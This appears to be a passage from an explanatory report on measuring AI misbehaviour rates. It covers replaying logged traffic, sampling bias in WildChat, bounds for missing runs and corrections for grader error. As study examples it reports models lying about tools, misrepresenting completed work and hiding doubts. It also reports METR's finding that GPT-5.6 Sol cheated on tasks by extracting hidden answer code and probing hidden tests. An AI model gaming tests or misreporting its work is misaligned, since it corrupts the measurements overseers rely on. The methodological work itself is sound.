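The largest errors came mainly from unrealistic replay. If the replay had matched the product perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was generating the replies with different software from the product's, which they have since fixed. This is encouraging because engineers can improve their software more easily than they can predict what users will do. But they made this fix after these forecasts, so the results don't show how much it helps.

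The developer can also measure the replay's bias before a release, by replaying the old model and comparing the result with its real rate. For GPT-5.2, the replay gave 37.6 cases of harassment per 100,000, but the real rate was 56.0. For GPT-5.4, the replay gave 36.5, and the real rate turned out to be 63.4. Scaling the forecast up by the same proportion as for GPT-5.2 gives 54, which is much closer. However, adjusting the forecast for help with non-violent wrongdoing in the same way would have made it worse, moving it from 12.0 to 8 when the real rate was 11.4. The direction forecasts compare one replay with another, so a constant bias cancels out, which may be one reason they did better than the rate forecasts.

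Replay is hardest for agents. A model working on code may make hundreds of tool calls in one turn, and each result depends on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tool results. They gave this second model the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services.

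The researchers tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. A model was given a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had none of this information, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it, which is about the rate expected from guessing. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own sessions, its rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones.

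This second result is more convincing, because a continuation can look real without eliciting the same behaviour. But it is also the easier case, since the simulator can reuse the original results whenever the model repeats its earlier steps. A new model that takes a different approach will make tool calls whose results are not in the log. The researchers also forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the paper does not compare this forecast with GPT-5.5's later behaviour in staff use.

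### Conversations missing from the log

OpenAI's frame omits much of the traffic. The ChatGPT study used only conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats and traffic from OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, the API (the interface for developers), and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It also excluded conversations with attached files, because the replay software couldn't handle them.

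Each of these exclusions can cause coverage error. Suppose that the included traffic makes up 60% of all messages and has 20 cases of some behaviour per 100,000, while the excluded traffic has 50. The rate over all messages is then

$$0.6 \times 20 + 0.4 \times 50 = 32,$$

so a perfect estimate for the included traffic is too low by more than a third. The excluded traffic probably does differ in ways that matter. Someone who uploads a long contract and asks for a summary gives the model an opportunity to claim that it read the whole document, and API customers often write system prompts unlike ChatGPT's.

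Checking the forecasts after release doesn't reveal this error, because the researchers applied the same exclusions to the production data. A forecast can match the later result perfectly and still be wrong about OpenAI's business customers. Williams and colleagues say their estimates are most representative of the filtered traffic.

Some of the exclusions are easier to remove than others. Engineers could add support for attachments, and the staff coding sessions show that replay can work for agents. Users who keep their data private are harder to include, and OpenAI can't assume they resemble other users, since people may opt out because they discuss sensitive matters. It could at least report how much of its traffic the frame covers, so readers could work out how much the excluded traffic might change a rate.

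Logs are also available to very few people. Outside researchers can replay public collections such as WildChat, though OpenAI found larger errors when it tried this. No other developer seems to have published a replication as of October 2026.

### From past traffic to future traffic

To apply a rate from the log to the next model's users, the developer has to make an assumption about how traffic will change, so this step relies on model-based inference.

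Traffic changes even when the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues tracked each category's rate week by week under GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. In the median category, the rate varied more within a single release than between releases, but the reverse was true for the categories with the largest changes. They caution that OpenAI also updated the system prompt during these periods, so users may not have caused all of the variation.

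The weekly variation suggests that the age of the log matters. The GPT-5.2 conversations date from 11 December to 31 January, and the GPT-5.4 results from 12 to 26 March, so nearly six weeks separate the two periods. The researchers chose a long window to cover seasonal differences, but now think that the most recent traffic might have been better. A short window can be unrepresentative, since a forecast based on the last week of December would reflect holiday use.

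New abilities are a more serious problem. Suppose that in 1% of messages after a release, users ask for something the old model couldn't do, such as running their computer for an hour. The old log contains no such requests, so replaying all of it wouldn't show the developer how the new model handles them. If the model misbehaves in 5% of these requests, that adds 50 cases of misbehavior per 100,000 messages, which is more than the total rate for GPT-5.4 in 14 of the 20 categories.

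New users can have a similar effect even if they send familiar kinds of request. When a school district adopts a chatbot, homework questions become more common, and the developer can correct for that by giving the homework conversations in the log more weight. This requires knowing the new mix of requests and having enough homework conversations in the log, since reweighting can't add requests that the log lacks.

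The GPT-5 series provides only limited evidence about such changes, because each model was a modest step from the one before. Williams and colleagues say that their results shouldn't be read as evidence of robustness to "step-changes in model affordances", meaning sudden changes in what a model can do. The 60 pairs of forecast and real rates also come from only three releases, and all the categories in one release share the same traffic and replay software. The effective sample size for predicting how traffic will change at the next release is therefore closer to three than to 60.

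More releases will help, as long as OpenAI keeps publishing the results next to the forecasts. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 includes estimates of disallowed content from replaying GPT-5.4's traffic, with a warning that both the traffic and the company's processing drift over time. The card for GPT-5.6, published in July 2026, includes forecasts of misaligned behaviour for ChatGPT and for internal use.

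After a release, a developer no longer has to rely on the old log. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI began running an automated monitor on all external use that involves tools. Because the monitor checks all of this traffic, its results have no sampling error, though it can still make mistakes. A developer could also give a new model to a randomly chosen 1% of users first, and grade a random sample of their conversations before deciding whether to release it to everyone else. Those users would write their own follow-up messages and try the new abilities, which replaying old conversations can't reproduce. The first week's conversations could still differ from those of the third month, once people have learned what the model is good for.

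## How wrong can a large sample be if nobody drew it at random, and can it be repaired?

Outside researchers rarely get access to a company's log. They can collect conversations that users choose to share, and these collections can be very large. But people who share may differ from people who don't, and they may share some conversations more readily than others. Nobody knows how likely any given conversation was to be included, so the collection is a non-probability sample, however large it is.

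Statisticians had started asking whether a 1% survey with a 60% response rate is more trustworthy than administrative records that cover 80% of the population but were not designed as a sample. Meng (2018) answered in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* with an equation for the exact error of any sample average.

### Three factors in the error

Let $y_i$ be the outcome for conversation $i$, and let the switch $I_i$ be 1 if the conversation is in the sample and 0 if it isn't. The sample contains $n$ of the $N$ conversations, a fraction $f = n/N$. Now imagine picking one conversation uniformly at random from all $N$, and let the averages $E$ refer to that pick. The sample average is the total of $y$ over the included conversations divided by their number, which equals $E[Iy]/E[I]$. Its error is therefore

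$$\bar{y}_S - \bar{y} = \frac{E[Iy]}{E[I]} - E[y] = \frac{E[Iy] - E[I]\,E[y]}{E[I]} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(I, y)}{f}.$$

A covariance is a correlation $\rho$ multiplied by two standard deviations. The outcome has standard deviation $\sigma$, and the switch has standard deviation $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, because it is 1 for a fraction $f$ of conversations and 0 for the rest. Substituting these gives

$$\bar{y}_S - \bar{y} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma.$$

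This is only algebra, so it holds for every sample, including one that nobody drew. It does require that the recorded outcomes are correct.

For example, suppose users donate 1 million of a service's 100 million conversations. The model flatters the user in 20% of all conversations, and the correlation between flattery and being donated is 0.005. The three factors are 0.005, 9.95 and 0.4, which multiply to an error of about 2 percentage points, so the donated conversations have a flattery rate of 22%. This error arises because users donate 1.10% of the conversations with flattery and 0.98% of the others, a difference that is hard to notice. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.04 percentage points and a 95% interval from 21.9% to 22.1%, but the true rate is about 50 standard errors below the estimate.

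A random sample of $m$ conversations has a typical error of $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$. Setting this equal to the size of the error above gives the *effective sample size*, the number of random conversations that would be about as accurate:

$$m = \frac{f}{(1-f)\,\rho^2} = \frac{0.01}{0.99 \times 0.000025} \approx 404.$$

The million donated conversations therefore carry about as much information about the rate as 400 random ones. Recruiting more donors may not help. If ten times as many people donate with the same preferences, the rate in the 10 million conversations is still 22%. The correlation rises to about 0.017, and the effective sample size stays at about 404.

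Covering more of the population helps if the correlation stays small. If a company is allowed to use 60% of its conversations and the correlation is 0.005, its sample is as accurate as a random sample of 60,000 conversations. Meng answers the original question with the same reasoning. The records covering 80% of the population are more accurate than the survey unless their correlation is more than about 26 times the survey's. The survey has a correlation too, because some people don't respond.

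### Large populations and rare behaviours

In an ordinary poll the size of the population hardly matters, because random selection keeps the correlation near zero. Luck still leaves a typical correlation of about $1/\sqrt{N-1}$, which is 0.0001 for 100 million conversations. For any sample, the error divided by the standard error of a random sample of the same size is

$$\sqrt{N-1}\;\rho.$$

A slight preference in selection, with a correlation of 0.005, produces an error of half a standard error in a population of 10,000, which is harmless, but 50 standard errors in a population of 100 million, which ruins the estimate.

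The figure of 0.005 comes from Meng's comparison of a large online survey with the results of the 2016 American election. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between intending to vote for Donald Trump and reporting it. On that estimate, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or some 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. In states with more voters, Trump's actual share lay, on average, further outside the survey's usual 95% interval.

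When a behaviour is rare, even a tiny correlation between the behaviour and being sampled can hide it completely. Suppose a model deceives users in 0.1% of conversations, and users donate 1% of all conversations but never a deceptive one. The donated sample then shows no deception, yet the correlation between deception and donation is only −0.003. That is the most negative value possible at these rates, so a correlation of −0.005 could not occur. An evaluator who studies rare behaviours therefore can't dismiss a correlation because it looks small.

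The evaluator also cannot estimate the correlation from the sample, because every conversation in it has the switch set to 1. With that value, the evaluator could use the equation to calculate the exact error and subtract it. Estimating the correlation requires some knowledge of the outcomes of conversations that the sample left out.

### Vaccine surveys with a known answer

In 2021, several online surveys asked American adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. State and local offices were reporting the doses they gave, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the totals. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared three of the surveys with these counts in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*.

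| Survey | Responses | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | about 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 per wave | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | about 1,000 per wave | 4 points |

The CDC's counts were imperfect, but even if they were off by 5%, the Facebook survey's error would still be between 14 and 20 points. The smallest survey's intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves, while the Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on a graph and far from that figure. Bradley and colleagues put the Facebook survey's effective sample size in April at below 10. Among roughly 255 million adults, a correlation of about 0.01 between responding to the survey and being vaccinated is enough to reduce it that much.

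All three surveys used random selection at some stage, but they selected from different lists. Facebook drew from its active users, and the Census Bureau drew from addresses for which it had a mobile number or email address. Ipsos had recruited its panel by post from a nearly complete list of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to people who had none.

The survey organisations also weighted their results, with limited success. The Facebook survey did not weight on education, and even after weighting, its share of people without a college degree was nearly 20 points too low. Since those people were less likely to be vaccinated, this explains part of its error. But the Census survey did weight on education and race, and it still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points in late May. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political allegiance and living in the countryside also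 affected who answered. They also weighted one wave of the Ipsos data using only the Facebook survey's age groups and gender. This raised the Ipsos overestimate by one point, to 2 points, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey. Most of the difference in accuracy therefore came from how Ipsos recruited people.

Comparing one month with the next cancels out a bias only if the bias is constant, and in the two large surveys the errors grew from a few points in January to 14 and 17 in May. Two of the three other online surveys that the researchers checked, all small or medium-sized, also missed the official figure. Smaller surveys have wider intervals, though, so a reader is less likely to be confident in a wrong number.

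### Oversampling rejected replies

Kawano and colleagues deliberately created a bias of this kind in the PRISM experiment. In PRISM, a participant's opening message went to up to four models. The participant rated each reply from 1 to 100 and picked one model to continue with. On each later turn, the participant rated two replies from that model and again picked one. The picked replies had an average rating of 81.7, and the others 54.1. Because of this gap, sampling the picked replies at only 0.54 times the rate of the others produced a bias about as large as that of a typical online opt-in panel.

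If participants picked 40% of the replies, the true average would be 65.1. Unweighted samples drawn this way would average 61.4, whether they contained 3,000 ratings or 14,000. Meng shows how quickly an interval around such a wrong value excludes the true one as it narrows. An interval of two standard errors on either side of the estimate contains the true value about half the time when the bias equals two standard errors, but almost never when it equals five. This is why the intervals in the PRISM experiment missed the true value so often.

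### Four repairs

Statisticians have several ways to adjust a non-probability sample. All of them use features recorded for the whole population, such as the topic, language and length of each conversation. Let $z_i$ be the features of conversation $i$.

**Weighting to known totals** is the simplest repair. The analyst sorts conversations into groups, such as coding sessions and chats. If the population has $N_g$ conversations in group $g$ and the sample has $n_g$, each sampled conversation in that group counts as $N_g/n_g$ conversations. The analyst needs only the population size of each group, which a company could publish without revealing any conversation. The method assumes that within each group, shared conversations show the behaviour as often as unshared ones. The labelled sample can't confirm this, because it contains no unshared conversations.

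With **estimated inclusion probabilities**, the analyst treats the sample as if it were a random draw with unknown chances. They fit a model $\hat\pi(z)$ of how likely a conversation with features $z$ is to be shared, and weight each shared conversation by $1/\hat\pi(z_i)$, as Horvitz and Thompson did with known probabilities. Fitting the model requires the features of individual unshared conversations, or of a random sample of them. The analyst must assume that sharing depends only on the recorded features, that every kind of conversation has some chance of being shared, and that the model has the right form. They can check how well the model predicts which conversations people share, but not whether people are more likely to share deceptive conversations than otherwise identical ones, since nobody has labelled the unshared ones.

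When a conversation's estimated probability of being included is small, a slight error in it can give that conversation far too much weight. Analysts often cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate more stable but brings back some of the bias. Meng doubts that any such weighting scheme can reduce the correlation to the level of a random sample when the population is large. For 100 million conversations, that level is about 0.0001.

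**An outcome model with poststratification** predicts the behaviour and leaves the sharing alone. The analyst uses the labelled conversations to fit a model $\hat m_g$ of the behaviour's rate in each group, then averages the predictions using the population's proportions:

$$\hat{R} = \sum_g \frac{N_g}{N}\,\hat{m}_g.$$

A statistical model is useful when there are many small groups, such as every combination of topic, language and length, because it can use similar groups to improve its estimate for a group with few labels. The analyst needs the population count for each combination, not just separate totals for topic and language. The method assumes that the relation between features and behaviour is the same in shared and unshared conversations. The analyst can hold back some labelled conversations to test the predictions, but these are all conversations that people shared.

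**Doubly robust** estimators combine the last two methods. They average the outcome model's predictions over the whole population, then use the weighted sample to correct the model's errors:

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{m}(z_i) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S} \frac{y_i - \hat{m}(z_i)}{\hat\pi(z_i)}.$$

If the outcome model is right, the errors in the second sum average to zero whatever the weights are. If the inclusion probabilities are right, the second sum removes any bias in the first. The estimate is therefore approximately correct in a large sample if either model is right. The estimate needs features for the whole population or for a random sample of it. Using two models can offer less protection than it seems to, because both use the same features. If people share conversations because of the behaviour itself, both models can be wrong in the same way, and this can't be detected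 from the labels.

Kawano and colleagues make a related point about *prediction-powered inference*, which uses an automated grader's predictions in the same kind of formula. In their example, this method doesn't remove the bias if the analyst ignores how the replies were selected, because the grader's errors on the sampled replies differ from those on the rest.

### One sample and two true rates

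Suppose a service has 20 million coding sessions and 80 million chats. Users donate 3% of the coding sessions and 0.5% of the chats, and a grader finds deception in 10% of the donated coding sessions and 1% of the donated chats.

| | Coding sessions | Chats | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the log | 20 million | 80 million | 100 million |
| Donated | 600,000 | 400,000 | 1 million |
| Deception rate in donated conversations | 10% | 1% | 6.4% |
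| True rate if donating is unrelated to deception within each type | 10% | 1% | 2.8% |
| True rate if users are twice as likely to donate a deceptive conversation | 5.3% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

Weighting each type of session by its known share of the log gives 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1%, or 2.8%. If donating is unrelated to deception within each type, this estimate is correct, and the raw rate was 3.6 points too high only because coding sessions make up 60% of the donations but 20% of the log. Weighting picked and rejected replies to their true shares would also remove the bias in the PRISM experiment, because the data record which replies participants picked and the chance of selection depended on nothing else.

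In the last row of the table, users who catch the model deceiving them want to show someone, so they donate those conversations at twice the rate. The weighted estimate is still 2.8%, but the true rate is 1.5%, because weighting corrected the mix of coding sessions and chats but not the higher donation rate for conversations where users caught deception.

The donated conversations and their labels are identical in the two cases, so an analyst cannot tell which case is true from those conversations and the totals in the log alone. When the type of conversation is the only feature, all four repairs give exactly 2.8%, so their agreement is not evidence that the figure is right.

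The analyst can still report how much the answer depends on the assumption. If users are $k$ times as likely to donate a deceptive conversation as an honest one of the same type, the true odds of deception in each type are the donated odds divided by $k$. Varying $k$ from one half to two gives true rates from 5.2% down to 1.5%. This range reflects the uncertainty much better than the ordinary confidence interval, which would be a small fraction of a point wide. But the limits on $k$ have to come from other evidence, such as interviews with donors or an earlier collection whose error is known. Meng similarly suggests using the correlations from one election to judge the polls before the next.

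Weighting on better-chosen features can also reduce the problem. Suppose users donate deceptive conversations more often only because they are annoyed, and annoyed users usually press a thumbs-down button. If a company published how many conversations of each type received a thumbs-down, the analyst could weight on that too. Weighting would then work if the button captured the annoyance completely. A survey can even weight on the outcome it is measuring. According to Bradley and colleagues, the AP–NORC panel has weighted its COVID surveys to the official vaccination count since June 2021. Its vaccination figure therefore has zero error by construction and no longer provides evidence that its other answers are accurate.

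The company itself can solve this at lower cost by drawing 1,000 conversations at random from the log and grading them. It would expect about 28 deceptive ones if the true rate is 2.8% and about 15 if it is 1.5%, so it could usually tell the two cases apart from the count. The million donations would still be useful for studying what the deceptive conversations look like.

### WildChat in place of a private log

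Outsiders can't draw those 1,000 conversations, and most often use WildChat instead. WildChat collected about a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their anonymised chats published. It therefore leaves out people who didn't want strangers reading their chats, and the models are now several generations old.

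OpenAI could check how far such data mislead because it knows what happened in its own product. Williams and colleagues ran deployment simulation with public chats in place of the log. For each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, they took 100,000 random WildChat conversations, had the model write a new final reply, and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in ChatGPT after release. The WildChat estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, against 1.75 for estimates from recent ChatGPT traffic. If a behaviour occurs in 50 of every 100,000 replies, an estimate wrong by a factor of 2.44 would be about 20 or 122, and one wrong by a factor of 1.75 would be about 29 or 88.

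That is better than one might expect, because the age of the chats, the people who shared them and the product they used could each have caused a large error, and the study used no weights to correct for any of them. But the individual errors varied widely around the average. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the comparison with two more OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5. They found that 95% of the estimates were within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the real rate, a factor of about 11. If the real rate were 50 in 100,000, that range would run from about 5 to 550. Since the rates they measured span four orders of magnitude, WildChat can usually separate common failures from very rare ones, but it can't reliably show that a failure's rate has doubled.

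An outsider would also have less information than OpenAI's grader, which could read the model's private reasoning. Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the grader to imitate an outsider's position. In the categories that concern misaligned conduct, the average error rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance. In the larger set of models, it rose from 3.6 to 4.0. The error for concealed uncertainty in that set roughly tripled, probably because it is hard to tell that a model hid its doubts without seeing them in its reasoning.

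The estimates were worst for behaviours related to agentic tasks. Sheahan and Carroll marked six of their 19 categories as most relevant to such tasks, including lying about tools, misrepresenting completed work and promising to work in the background. They report that raw errors in these six were about 37 times as large as in the others. That figure can't be the same kind of average as the 3.6 above, which covers all eight conduct categories, including these six. A few extreme ratios probably account for much of the 37-fold difference. Even so, a separate measure that allows for chance in small counts also showed significantly larger errors for the six.

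WildChat contains few conversations in which such behaviour could arise. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% were a single greeting. Suppose a model lies about its tools in 2% of the tasks that need them. If such tasks make up 10% of a product's messages, the real rate is 200 lies per 100,000 messages. If they make up only 0.5% of the public chats, the estimate from those chats is 10 per 100,000. An analyst who knew both shares could give the tool-using chats 20 times their weight, but in a sample of 100,000 the adjusted estimate would depend on about ten deceptive replies to requests from 2023 or 2024. Weighting can't correct for tasks missing from the sample, such as spending an hour editing a large codebase, which nobody was asking chatbots to do then.

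Despite the shortage of tasks, an old prompt can reveal a new failure if it gives the model an opportunity to fail in that way. When GPT-5.1 replied to the old chats, it engaged in calculator hacking (using its browser as a calculator while appearing to search) at about the same rate as in ChatGPT. The models in the original conversations did not do this.

### Can other developers use OpenAI's error figure?

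An auditor who replays WildChat with another company's model cannot assume that OpenAI's average error applies to the result. As with generated prompts, the error depends on how the prompts differ from those in real use and on how the model responds to each. OpenAI measured its average error using its own traffic and models, and both would be different for another developer.

Differences in traffic alone can greatly change the error. Suppose two companies have identical models that deceive users in 1% of coding requests and 0.1% of other requests, and that coding makes up 10% of the public chats. The replay gives 0.19% for both models. If coding is 15% of the first company's traffic, its real rate is 0.235%, and the estimate is too low by a factor of 1.2. If the second company sells mainly to programmers and coding is 60% of its traffic, its real rate is 0.64%, and the same estimate is too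 low by a factor of 3.4. An auditor who had checked the method only at the first company would expect far too small an error at the second.

WildChat may also predict the behaviour of OpenAI's models unusually well, because its users were talking to those models. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear whether it works equally well for other companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll also measured both the replayed and the real rates with OpenAI's full set of safety systems in place, whereas an auditor who reaches a model through a developer interface may be testing it without the system prompt and filters that protect users of the finished product. Sheahan and Carroll did run 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four developers and could rank the models, but they had no real rates from the other companies to check the results against.

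The warning about agents is more likely to apply to other developers, because its main cause is that WildChat lacks long tasks with tools. The replay will probably give poor estimates of failures in those tasks for any developer whose customers use models that way. It also gives any model's rate on WildChat itself, with an ordinary margin of error, as long as the auditor describes the result as a rate on WildChat.

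A developer can learn the error for its own product only by repeating OpenAI's comparison with its own traffic. Williams and colleagues encourage other companies to do this, and the companies would need to publish only total rates, not conversations. If a company reported that lies about tools were 20 times as common in its product as in the replay, auditors could multiply their estimate for its next model by 20. This assumes that the ratio stays the same from one model to the next, which the company could check after each release.

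## What if outputs are missing, misgraded or changed by the test?

Even with a perfect choice of prompts, a reported rate can be wrong. Some replies may never arrive, the grader may mislabel others, and the model may behave differently because it detects a test. Survey statisticians would call the first problem non-response and the other two measurement error.

### Runs without a usable answer

Sometimes a run crashes because a server fails, or the model reaches the token limit before finishing its answer. A provider's filter may replace the reply with an error message. A reply may also be in a form that the grading software can't read, such as a paragraph instead of a letter from A to D.

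Whether a refusal counts as a missing answer depends on what the evaluator is estimating. If they want to know how often a model helps people write malware, a refusal is a complete answer and counts as a "no". If they want to know whether the model can write malware, a refusal is a missing answer, and scoring it as a failure would understate the model's ability.

When a provider's filter blocks the reply to a request for malware, the block counts as an answer in a study of the finished product, because the user receives no malware, but as missing data in a study of the underlying model. The distinction matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the provider's filter. Anzen Research, a small independent auditor, warns in its audit of the open-weight model K3 that some of the refusal figures reflect the provider's behaviour as well as the model's.

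Suppose an evaluator starts 1,000 runs, 50 are unusable, and 19 of the other 950 show the behaviour. Dropping the unusable runs gives 19 in 950, or 2%. That is right only if the missing runs would have shown the behaviour about as often as the rest. Without any assumption about them, the evaluator can still calculate the two extremes. If none of the 50 would have shown the behaviour, the rate is 19 in 1,000, or 1.9%. If all of them would have, it is 69 in 1,000, or 6.9%. In general, if a share $r$ of the runs is usable and a share $\hat{p}$ of those shows the behaviour, the rate over all runs lies between

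$$r\hat{p} \quad\text{and}\quad r\hat{p} + (1 - r).$$

The gap between these *worst-case bounds* equals the share of missing runs, so starting 100,000 runs would not narrow it if 5% still failed. The bounds also leave out sampling error, which would widen the range to roughly 1.1% to 8.5% if the 1,000 runs were a random sample.

The upper bound is very pessimistic, but the evaluator can work out how many of the missing runs would have to show the behaviour to change a decision. If the limit for release is 3%, at least 11 of the 50 missing runs would have to show it to reach that limit. That is 22%, or eleven times the rate in the usable runs. Such a high rate is hard to believe if an overloaded server caused the failures, but quite plausible if they came from a filter that screens for the behaviour being studied.

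An evaluator also has an advantage over a pollster, because a failed run usually leaves a log. Suppose 30 of the 50 runs failed before the model wrote anything. The evaluator can safely repeat these, and one of the repeats shows the behaviour. The other 20 reached the token limit, and three had shown the behaviour by then. That makes 23 known cases and 17 unresolved runs, so the bounds narrow to 2.3% and 4.0%.

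Repeating runs that failed partway through is a mistake if the model's actions caused the failures. Suppose a model tampers with its test environment in 10% of runs, and tampering always crashes the environment. An evaluator who restarts every crashed run until it finishes will record a tampering rate of zero.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

How unusable runs were treated had a much larger effect in a real evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need for it. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate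 submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The first and last rows are much like worst-case bounds, and they differ by a factor of at least 24. The interval from 5 to 40 hours contains neither of the other two estimates because it covers only the uncertainty that remains after choosing a scoring rule.

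Each rule suits a different question. A customer who would reject work obtained by cheating should count it as failure. For someone who wants to know what the model could do honestly, the result is missing, since a model that took a shortcut might also have succeeded without it. Discarding those runs treats them as missing for reasons unrelated to the task. METR found that this left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model can satisfy the scoring software, which is a poor guide to its usefulness.

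METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It instead concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. That seems right, and publishing all three figures was more useful to readers than publishing only the standard one. But the figures still depend on METR having found the cheating.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

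A *grader* is the person or model that decides whether an output shows the behaviour. Its *sensitivity*, $s$, is the share of replies with the behaviour that it flags. Its *specificity*, $c$, is the share of replies without the behaviour that it leaves alone. If the true rate is $R$, the grader flags a share

$$q = sR + (1-c)(1-R)$$

of all replies. The first term counts correct flags and the second counts false alarms. Solving for $R$ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests:

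$$R = \frac{q + c - 1}{s + c - 1}.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for language models that grade other models. Suppose a grader with 80% sensitivity and 99.7% specificity flags 0.5% of replies. The corrected rate is 0.002/0.797, or 0.25%. In 100,000 replies, the counts would be as follows.

| | Show the behaviour | Do not | All |
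|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 201 | 299 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 99,450 | 99,500 |
| All | 251 | 99,749 | 100,000 |

About 60% of the flags are false alarms, even though the grader wrongly flags only three in every thousand harmless replies. If its specificity were 99.5%, the corrected rate would be zero, because false alarms would account for all 500 flags.

False alarms and missed cases partly cancel. Lee and colleagues show that the raw rate is too high when the behaviour is rare and too low when it is common. For this grader, the switch from too high to too low happens at a true rate of about 1.5%. Developers often report misbehaviour rates well below that, so false alarms are likely to be the larger problem, as long as the grader's sensitivity is reasonably good.

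The correction requires a *calibration set*, a set of replies labelled by both people and the grader. If it contains 100 replies with the behaviour and 1,000 without, Lee and colleagues' formula gives the corrected rate of 0.25% a standard error of 0.22 percentage points and a 95% interval from zero to about 0.7%. About 98% of the estimate's variance comes from uncertainty about specificity, because 1,000 harmless replies would produce around three false alarms if specificity were 99.7% and five if it were 99.5%, which is too small a difference to tell the two apart reliably. Labelling 20,000 harmless replies would reduce the standard error to about 0.06 percentage points, while grading more replies automatically would barely change it.

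With too few labels, the correction can produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated specificity for films from just three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. The researchers sensibly kept the raw rates as their main result. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 to judge whether comments in scientific reviews were similar, set a corrected rate to zero whenever the raw rate was below the grader's false-alarm rate of 3.2%. Such a zero means that false alarms could explain every flag, but the behaviour may still occur.

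The correction can also fail when a grader misses most bad replies. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated grader for customer transactions with a sensitivity of roughly 20%. It flagged nothing in one batch, and the correction can't produce a positive estimate from zero flags. If its misses were independent, a grader with 20% sensitivity would have an 11% chance of missing all of ten bad replies.

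### Comparing models with the same grader

An evaluator might measure a grader's accuracy on one model and apply the same correction to the next. This is valid if the grader's errors depend only on whether the reply truly shows the behaviour. Lee and colleagues point out that the calibration set then need not resemble the test set. It could contain equal numbers of deceptive and honest replies, which is useful when deception is rare.

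The assumption is easy to violate. If a new model writes more persuasive excuses, the grader may miss more of its lies, and the corrected rate will fall even if the model lies as often as before. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the correction multiplies this kind of mismatch by $1/J$, where $J = s + c - 1$ is the correction's denominator. $J$ is 0 for a grader that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect grader.

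Fiedler tested two models on multiple-choice questions with known answers. One grader had a $J$ of 0.64 for one model's mathematics answers and 0.67 for the other's, so sharing a correction would have done little harm. In biology, the same grader's $J$ was 0.18 for the first model and 0.53 for the second, and a comparison with a shared correction favoured the wrong model with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring $J$ separately for each model before sharing a correction, although this uses some of the labels that sharing would save.

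### Adding trusted labels from a random sample

*Prediction-powered inference* avoids the need to know sensitivity and specificity. The evaluator grades every reply automatically, has people label a random sample, and uses their labels to correct the automatic rate. Let $f_i$ be 1 if the grader flags reply $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $y_i$ be the trusted label. With $N$ replies in total and a simple random sample $S$ of $n$, the estimate is

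$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S}(y_i - f_i).$$

The second term estimates the grader's average error. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) notes that $E[f] + E[y - f] = E[y]$, so the grader's bias cancels however large it is. If the evaluator is more likely to label some replies than others, each error must be divided by the probability that its reply was labelled, as in Horvitz and Thompson's estimator.

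Mozer (2026) points out in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that survey statisticians have had this formula since 1976. They called it the *difference estimator* and used it to combine a prediction for everyone in a population with measurements of a sample. Mozer complains that the machine learning literature does not fully acknowledge this, although *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the newer name, states that its estimator of a mean is the difference estimator.

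In the example with 100,000 replies, suppose people label a random 2,000 and find the behaviour in five. Among the same 2,000, the grader flagged ten replies, of which four were real cases and six were harmless. The correction is (5 − 10)/2,000, or −0.25 percentage points, which lowers the estimate from the grader's 0.5% to 0.25%.

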